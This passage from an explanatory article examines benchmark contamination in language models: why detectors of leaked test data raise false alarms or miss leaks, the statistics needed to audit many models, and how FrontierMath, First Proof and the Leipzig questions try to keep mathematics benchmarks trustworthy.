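Phi-2 is the least settled case. Its drop on GSM1k is too large to be explained by chance alone, but ConStat's machine-written questions may be easier for the model than questions written by people.

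### False alarms from dates and style

Researchers test a detector on texts that were in a model's training data and texts that were not. They often take the second group from after the model's training cutoff, so the two groups also differ in date. A detector can then appear to work when it is only distinguishing newer texts from older ones.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, compared published detectors, which query a model, with "blind" classifiers, which look only at the texts. The blind classifiers did better than the best published detectors on all eight of the published collections of seen and unseen material they tested.

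In the WikiMIA collection, the seen passages come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the unseen passages come from pages dated 2023 or later. The simplest blind rule extracts every date in a passage and labels the passage as seen if all of them fall before 2023. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this rule identified 52.3% of the seen passages, compared with 43.2% for the best published detector. A classifier that used the words in each passage identified 94.7%.

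Closer matching reduced the problem but did not remove it. Another team compared research papers posted in February 2023 with papers posted in March. GPT-4 came out in the middle of March, and the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a marker from one conference's template. In a collection of old books from Project Gutenberg, the seen and unseen books had similar publication dates, but the website had changed the format of the notes at the start of its files, for example by ending web links in ".html" instead of ".htm". A blind classifier used such details to catch 55.1% of the seen books at a false-alarm rate of 1%, three times as many as the best detector.

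The detectors may still find training data, but these collections can't show that they do. None of the collections is a mathematics benchmark, but audits of mathematics benchmarks face the same difficulty. For instance, GSM8K's solutions contain tags around each calculation, so a reference set without those tags would differ from GSM8K in a way unrelated to training.

Das and colleagues recommend testing detectors on models whose developers randomly split the text into training and held-out parts. Pythia is one such model, because its training corpus, the Pile, has an official test set. This test is hard because texts from the same source can be so similar that a model's familiarity with the training part carries over to the held-out part. When Zarzecki and colleagues ran CoDeC on 16 held-out parts of the Pile, it wrongly marked all of them as contaminated. But testing with held-out texts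 that differ too much from the training texts makes a detector look better than it is.

Lau and colleagues compared detectors in two tests. In the first, the seen and unseen datasets differed in date and content. In the second, they fine-tuned models on datasets chosen at random from a single pool. The table shows the share of seen datasets that each detector caught at a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

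| Detector | Caught, different datasets | Caught, random selections |
|---|---|---|
| CoDeC | 85.3% | 79.6% |
| Output-token version of CoDeC's idea | 89.9% | 68.0% |
| Probability of the least likely tokens | 12.4% | 62.2% |
| Loss alone | 16.3% | 55.4% |
| Loss compared with file compression | 20.2% | 0.8% |

The last method divides the model's loss by a measure of how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, to allow for repetitive text. It was the best of the three simple methods in the first test but useless in the second. Lau and colleagues suggest that part of its earlier success came from differences between the datasets. The other two methods improved in the second test, probably because fine-tuning on a small collection leaves a much stronger trace than pretraining.

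When contamination is rare, many of the flags raised by even a fairly good detector can be wrong. Suppose an auditor runs CoDeC on 100 model-dataset pairs, ten of them contaminated. At the rates in the first test, it would flag about 8.5 of those ten and 4.5 of the 90 clean ones, so about a third of its flags would be wrong. If 50 of the 100 were contaminated, only about one flag in 18 would be wrong.

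### Which assumptions fail?

In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) reviewed 50 papers on detection and sorted the methods' assumptions into eight categories. They tested three of these on text used in pretraining, and methods based on them did little better than random guessing. The table lists some of the assumptions they found problems with in their review.

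| Assumption | Why it can fail |
|---|---|
| A model gives higher probabilities to text it has seen than to text it has not. | Simple text and text on familiar subjects also get high probabilities. |
| A model gives a much higher probability to a seen text than to a slightly altered copy. | The altered copy may contain rarer words, which lower its probability anyway. |
| A model that has seen a text gives it a much higher probability than another model that has not. | In tests across several kinds of text, such comparisons were close to guessing. |
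| A model can recite what it has seen. | Exact recall usually takes repeated exposure, and it is more common in larger models. |
| A clean model finds every order of a benchmark's questions equally likely. | This may not hold for coding and reasoning tasks. |

One contamination test compares how well a model predicts a benchmark in its published order and in shuffled orders. The test assumes that a model that has never seen the benchmark would find every order equally easy to predict. If the benchmark groups its questions by topic, the published order will be easier to predict even for such a model, so the test can wrongly indicate contamination.

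Fu and colleagues suggest that language models may learn what a kind of text is like without memorising individual examples. Their experiments tested single passages, many of which may have appeared only once in a model's training data. Popular benchmark questions have many copies online, and an audit of a whole benchmark can combine weak signals from hundreds of questions. In the first test by Lau and colleagues, CoDeC's AUC was 0.961 for whole datasets but 0.856 for single texts. The review by Fu and colleagues therefore gives more reason to doubt a claim that one particular question leaked than to doubt an audit of GSM8K as a whole.

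Searching the training data avoids these assumptions, but it requires access to the data. When Fu and colleagues checked the top ten models on one public leaderboard in October 2024, none of the developers had disclosed their full training data.

### Missed cases

A fixed threshold can miss contamination, as one widely available detector shows. The detector compares a model's loss on each question with its loss on altered versions of that question. The score is the share of questions for which fewer than a tenth of the altered versions have a lower loss than the original. The developer recommends calling a model contaminated if its score is above 0.85.

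Dekoninck and colleagues tested the detector on 61 models that they had deliberately trained on benchmark questions or paraphrases of them. It detected 16.4% of these models, while ConStat detected 98.4%. Lan and colleagues ran the detector on Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math, whose developers report training them on the training splits of GSM8K and MATH. It cleared both models on both benchmarks, with scores of 0.42 on GSM8K and 0.73 on MATH for Qwen2.5-Math, and 0.05 and 0.37 for DeepSeek-Math.

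A lower threshold would have caught some of these cases, but to know how low to set it, an auditor needs questions that the model has certainly not seen. Dekoninck and colleagues set the thresholds for four older detectors using the clean half of each benchmark, and even then the best detector caught only 70.5% of the contaminated models. A threshold that works for one model may also fail for another, because the signal depends on the model's size, its training method and how often it saw the questions.

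*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* warns that later training can weaken detectors, and rewording can weaken them too. A clean verdict is therefore informative only if the method has caught similar leaks in similar models.

### Sixty models and three false alarms

Suppose an auditor tests 60 clean models at the 5% significance level. On average, three of them will look contaminated by chance (60 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

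1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.95.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 60 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.05/60, or about 0.00083. This keeps the probability of even one false alarm at 5% or less, but it also misses more real cases.

Dekoninck and colleagues used a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged models. The auditor sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

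p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × 0.05.

The procedure then flags the k models with the smallest p-values. Suppose the four smallest of 60 p-values are 0.0002, 0.0010, 0.0020 and 0.0040, and their limits are 0.0008, 0.0017, 0.0025 and 0.0033. Only the first three of these are within their limits. If no later p-value is within its limit, the procedure flags three models, whereas the Bonferroni correction would flag only the first.

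The number of tests also depends on how many measures and prompts an audit uses. Lan and colleagues' audit of Qwen and GPT models has 24 tests, so the Bonferroni significance threshold is 0.0021. GPT-4o's result on MATH-500 meets this threshold, with a p-value below 0.001 for accuracy, but its result on GSM8K (about 0.015) does not.

Correcting for multiple comparisons does not help when all the comparisons share the same flaw. In the GSM1k audit, 17 of the 63 models showed significant drops, far more than the one or two expected by chance. But all 63 models answered the same questions, so a slight difference in difficulty between GSM1k and GSM8K could have made many of the drops significant at once.

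### How many questions does an audit need?

An audit can also miss real inflation because it uses too few questions. Its power is the probability that it will detect a true gap of a given size. To detect a gap between success rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each of two independent sets needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the power. For a model that would score 80% on the benchmark and 75% on new questions, this gives

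n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090.

GSM8K's test split and GSM1k each have slightly more questions than an audit needs to reliably detect a gap between 80% and 75% accuracy. With 500 questions in each set, an audit would detect that gap only about 47% of the time. Detecting a gap half as large, between 80% and 77.5%, takes about 4,200 questions in each set. AIME has only 30 questions per year, so for a model that solves about half of them, comparing two years can reliably reveal only a gap of roughly 36 points or more.

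Pairing questions changes the number. If each new question is a paraphrased or renumbered version of an old one, the auditor can use McNemar's test, as Lan and colleagues did. Let b be the share of pairs in which it gets only the original right and c the share in which it gets only the new version right. The number of pairs needed is about

n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

Suppose the model gets only the original right in 10% of pairs and only the new version right in 5%. The gap is still 5 points, but 460 pairs are enough to detect it. If success on one version is independent of success on the other, those shares rise to 20% and 15%, and the auditor again needs 1,090 pairs. Pairing therefore helps most when the two versions are very similar. GSM1k's questions have no counterparts in GSM8K, so an audit that uses them can't benefit from pairing.

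The number of questions an audit needs depends on what it measures. Lan and colleagues tested a model they had deliberately contaminated, varying the number of questions. Token probabilities gave strong evidence of contamination with 50 to 100 questions, while accuracy needed 200 to 500. Checking whether the model's immediate answer matched its answer after reasoning required about 1,000 questions.

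### Steps of a sound audit

For an auditor who wants to test 60 models on GSM8K, the evidence suggests seven steps.

1. State the hypothesis before testing. "The test questions were in the training data" and "the score is higher than it would be on equally hard new questions" need different methods. Fu and colleagues also distinguish a benchmark of which a model has seen at least one question from one that it has seen in full. The auditor should fix the exact model versions, the split, the prompts and the threshold in advance.

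2. Try the method on models with known training data. Aquila2-34B, which trained on the whole GSM8K test split, is a natural positive case. Older models such as Pythia can serve as clean ones. Models fine-tuned on part of the benchmark show how large a leak has to be before the method detects it, though they may make detection look easier than it is after ordinary pretraining.

3. Match the reference set to the benchmark in difficulty, style, format and length. A blind classifier should then try to tell the two apart from the text alone. If it succeeds, the auditor should find out which features gave them away and remove them where possible. A failure is reassuring about style but says nothing about difficulty, which needs a separate check with people or clean models.

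4. Correct for the number of tests, counting every model, measure and prompt, including those that found nothing.

5. Report the size of each effect with an interval, as well as the p-value. "Inflated by 8.3 points, and probably by at least 4.5" tells a reader how much to discount a score. For a model with no significant gap, the interval shows how much inflation the audit could have missed.

6. Combine kinds of evidence that don't share the same weakness. GSM1k and ConStat both start from a model's score on the same GSM8K questions, so a lucky result on those questions would widen both gaps. Agreement between a score comparison and a test of whether the model can complete the questions word for word is more convincing.

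7. Ask the developer, ideally before publishing. The auditor should ask whether the training data included either split, how the developer searched for copies and whether anyone used GSM8K to choose between versions. A sincere denial can still be wrong, so the useful answer is a description of the search. If the developer finds the questions, as BAAI did, it can settle what the outside tests could only suggest.

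## What do the findings mean for published leaderboards?

Few leaderboards come with an audit, so readers have to decide for themselves how much to trust the scores. They usually want to know how many questions of a certain kind a model can solve, which of two models is better, or how fast models are improving.

Inflation makes the scores themselves the least reliable part of a leaderboard. ConStat's estimate implies that Mistral-7B, which scored 39% on GSM8K, would have scored about 31% on equally hard questions it hadn't seen. On AIME 2024, most models scored 10 to 20 points higher than their results on the 2025 exam predicted. The strongest models show almost no inflation on GSM8K. Readers can't correct for inflation by subtracting a standard amount, because it differs between models and benchmarks, and audits of the same model often disagree.

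### When does inflation change the order?

Suppose model A scores 83% and model B scores 80%. If 5 points of A's score are inflation and none of B's are, A would score 78% on equally hard new questions and B would be 2 points ahead. If B has the inflated score instead, A's true lead is 8 points. If both have 5 points of inflation, A is still ahead by 3. In general,

true lead = published lead − (A's inflation − B's inflation),

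so the order changes only if A's inflation exceeds B's by more than the published lead.

If two models have memorised the same share of a benchmark, the gap between their scores narrows but their order stays the same. Suppose they would solve 80% and 70% of new questions, and each has memorised the answers to a fifth of the benchmark. If the memorised questions are typical of the rest, the scores become 84% and 76%. The lead shrinks from 10 points to 8 because the weaker model would otherwise have got more of the memorised questions wrong.

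The audits found that some models' scores were inflated much more than others. On GSM8K, ConStat's estimates ranged from about zero for Llama 2 70B to more than 7 points for each of the top three 7B models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Inflation varies because developers use different data, some choose between versions of a model by its benchmark score, and strong models have less room for inflation. The problem is worse at the top of a leaderboard, because an inflated score helps a model get there.

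In the GSM1k audit, Phi-2 was 1.4 points ahead of Llama 2 70B on GSM8K but 4.0 points behind it on the new questions. Among 13 of the audited models, ranging from Phi-1.5 at 32% to GPT-4o at 93%, only three of the 78 possible pairs changed order, and the models in each of those three pairs were less than 5 points apart on GSM8K. A 20-point lead on a leaderboard is very probably real, but a 3-point lead may not be.

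Even without contamination, a 3-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference between scores of 83% and 80% is about 2.5 points on the 500 questions of MATH-500 and about 10 points on one year's AIME.

### Can inflation look like progress?

Contamination tends to inflate scores more over time, because a benchmark's questions are more likely to be in the training data of later models. Suppose the best model scores 60% on a new exam, and a year later another model scores 75%, of which 10 points come from contamination. Then only 5 of the 15 points of apparent progress are real.

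Contamination can't explain the long-term progress on leaderboards, because the leading models also do very well on new questions. They scored about 95% on GSM1k in 2024 and close to 100% on AIME 2026. Contamination can make a single gain look larger or earlier than it was. It matters more when researchers compare small open-weight models on old tests. On MATH-500, for example, training with random rewards produced misleading gains.

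### Other errors of the same size

Contamination is one of several things that can shift a score by 5 points or more, and some of the others lower it.

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI released a second version in June 2026 after an audit. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones out of 350, so 42% had errors. If every error had kept a correct solver from reaching the official answer, a perfect model could have scored at most 58% on the old version.

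According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores rose "across the board" after the corrections, but the ranking of the models stayed similar. This is what one would expect if the faulty problems had lowered all the models' scores in roughly the same way. The uncorrected scores were much too low but still ranked the models roughly correctly.

Corrections can also change the scores of individual models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page on the hardest part of the benchmark, records that five OpenAI models or settings each had a correct answer mistakenly marked wrong. Each of the 48 private problems in that part is worth 2.1 points. Server failures may also have lowered Grok 4's score, since errors or timeouts affected eight of its 48 attempts and Epoch AI generally marked these as wrong.

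*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes the mathematicians' collection, which shows how much the choice of tools can matter. The table compares this effect with some from other tests.

| What changed | Model and test | Score before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution switched on, with more reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, Leipzig questions | 68% / 90% |
| Official chat template removed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 50.6% / 72.2% |
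| People read the answers instead of a program | Claude 3 Opus, GSM8K | 80.2% / 95.5% |
| Estimated inflation subtracted | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 39.0% / 30.7% |

The same list should include an error that Schaeffer and colleagues found in a testing program, which marked about 30% of MATH's own solutions as wrong.

The order of two models can even depend on whether a leaderboard reports the best of several attempts or the average. When each model had 20 attempts at each of the 100 Leipzig questions, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 questions at least once and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 40, but Gemini was right in 20% of its attempts and Claude in 15%.

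Errors in marking and prompting are often easier to fix than contamination. Anyone who has the model's responses can mark them again, and a tester can rerun the model with a different prompt, but rerunning a published model doesn't undo its training on leaked questions.

### Private questions and who can see them

The most obvious defence against leaks is to keep the questions private, as Epoch AI does with all but 12 of FrontierMath's problems. But whoever pays for the questions may want access to them in return.

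OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was involved.

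OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. According to Fortune (2025), a contractor for Epoch AI then complained publicly, and Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* argued that OpenAI would run a bigger legal risk by breaking a written commitment.

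*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI ran its own test of o3 in April 2025 and got a lower score than OpenAI had. The gap isn't evidence of a leak, though it looks suspicious. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI may have used more computation or better supporting software, and that OpenAI tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290.

Epoch AI withheld some of the solutions from OpenAI, which allows a more direct check. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it does have, its models should do better on those problems than on the rest. The table combines results from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

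| Model | Part of FrontierMath | Solutions open to OpenAI | Solutions kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

In Tiers 1–3, the gap is in the direction a leak would produce, but it is only about 1.3 standard errors. In Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems that OpenAI couldn't see, perhaps because those problems are easier. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant. But with only 53 solutions kept back, the check on Tiers 1–3 can reliably detect only gaps of about 21 points or more. It is good evidence that the model hadn't memorised most of the solutions, but only weak evidence against its having memorised some of them.

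Private tests have other drawbacks. Testing a closed model means sending the questions to its provider. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Epoch AI avoided the developer's servers and used another company's, but those failed so often that Epoch AI tested the model on only 100 randomly chosen problems. Secrecy also limits who can find mistakes. Outsiders could not check most of the FrontierMath problems, which is probably one reason so many errors remained for a year and a half.

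### Research problems with unpublished proofs

Another response is to write new questions, use them once and then publish them. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, does this with problems from its contributors' own work that they have solved but whose proofs they have not published. *First Proof* (2026), the paper on the original ten problems, limits the aim to finding and proving answers, and leaves out choosing good questions or inventing new theories.

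*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes unusually strict precautions. Contributors could discuss their problems with an AI system only through a service that kept no data. The organisers ran the AI systems themselves, with no human help during the test, and about 30 experts graded the anonymised proofs as they would for a journal. At least one of the four systems produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems.

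A new problem can still closely resemble a published one. One of the ten resembled a problem that its author had already solved in print, and three systems solved it by adapting the old proof. Several of the solutions copied the earlier paper's terminology and labels without citing it. The systems had to work out how to adapt the proof, but this is less impressive than finding a solution without an earlier proof to follow. The same concern applies to the eight AIME 2025 questions with similar versions online.

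First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a system combining models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, solved nine of ten problems in October 2026 at a cost of $1,888. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil's score can't be used to rank any one of the models it combines. The entrant built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved none, although open-weight models had been only about four months behind on general benchmarks in May. This contrast could come from inflated scores on older benchmarks, from differences that long proofs expose and easier tests don't, or from the different supporting software the systems ran on.

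First Proof's main weakness is its small number of problems. With ten, the two-problem gap between ProofCouncil and Astra could easily be due to chance, and each decision by the referees is worth 10 points. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system in the second batch solved "six or seven" problems. The count was uncertain because some proofs were on the borderline between minor and major flaws. The batches can't simply be combined, because both the problems and the scoring changed between the last two, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling them. First Proof therefore gives good evidence that the best systems can prove new results, but it doesn't reliably show how fast they are improving.

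### The 100 Leipzig questions

Stump and colleagues' collection is larger and easier to mark. In April and May 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with definite answers, mostly at a workshop in Leipzig. The solutions had to rely on published research but go beyond what a paper would contain. Four rounds of testing followed.

| Round | Date in 2026 | Attempts per question | Solved by the best model | Still unsolved by any model |
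|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 13 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 2 | May 22 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 3 | June 2 | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| 4 | September 28 | 1 | 91 | 1 |

The rise from 44 to 91 in four and a half months is not a clean measure of progress. Models could search the web and run code in the last round but not in the first. The questions, though not their answers, had also been online since June, and every model that Stump and colleagues list in the last round was released after that. They expect scores to keep rising for reasons unrelated to ability as the papers behind the questions enter training data, and they say this may already have begun. They therefore treat the series of dated results, rather than any single score, as the outcome.

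The rule for choosing questions also lowered the first-round scores. A question qualified only if at least two of five particular models got it wrong. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the same models should do better on another try, and all three models tested in both rounds did. GPT-5.5, for example, solved 44 questions in the first round and was right in 52% of its attempts in the second. Differences in how the team and its contractor ran the models may have contributed to the improvement.

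Mistakes are a problem here too. An AI review flagged possible mathematical errors in 16 submissions. The authors revised 12 questions and removed three. They later corrected four more answers, three of which now match the answers GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

### What developers disclose

Developers could make leaderboard scores easier to interpret by publishing what they trained on and how they searched it for test questions. But a developer can disclose only the leaks it knows about, as BAAI's case showed. Disclosing the training data also doesn't show how much it affected the score. OpenAI's statement about GPT-4, for instance, didn't include how much the GSM8K training questions had added to the model's 92.0% score.

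Developers of leading models have moved to harder tests. When OpenAI presented GPT-5.2 as a model for science and mathematics, it cited a score of 40.3% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on the corrected version, so that benchmark also has little room left for higher scores. GSM8K and MATH-500 remain common in research on smaller models, where audits of these benchmarks matter most.

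### Proofs with no published answer to memorise

Inflated scores don't show that language models can't do mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to many optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof comes with a computer-checked version. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said its construction is completely new. The model may have learned useful techniques from published papers, as mathematicians do, but it could not have memorised the proof.

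There were other successes. OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts that month, according to *姚期智杨植麟联手，让数学家松了一口气* on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. Of these, 103 were still open and 93 were partly solved. Not every problem in that count was really open. The oldest entry on its list of full solutions is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948.

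Tests with fixed rules give a better idea of how often models succeed. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), researchers chose 68 open problems in advance, allowed $300 of computation for each and had a program check every proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. More attempts and a larger budget produced further solutions. TCSExam, a November 2026 test of research in theoretical computer science, also includes open conjectures, and none of the models tested on it solved one unaided.

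A low success rate on open problems is compatible with great ability, because specialists had failed to solve these problems. Even two solutions are stronger evidence of original mathematics than a perfect score on an old exam. But those solutions came from a leading model with a generous budget, so they give no reason to trust one small model's 3-point lead over another on MATH-500.
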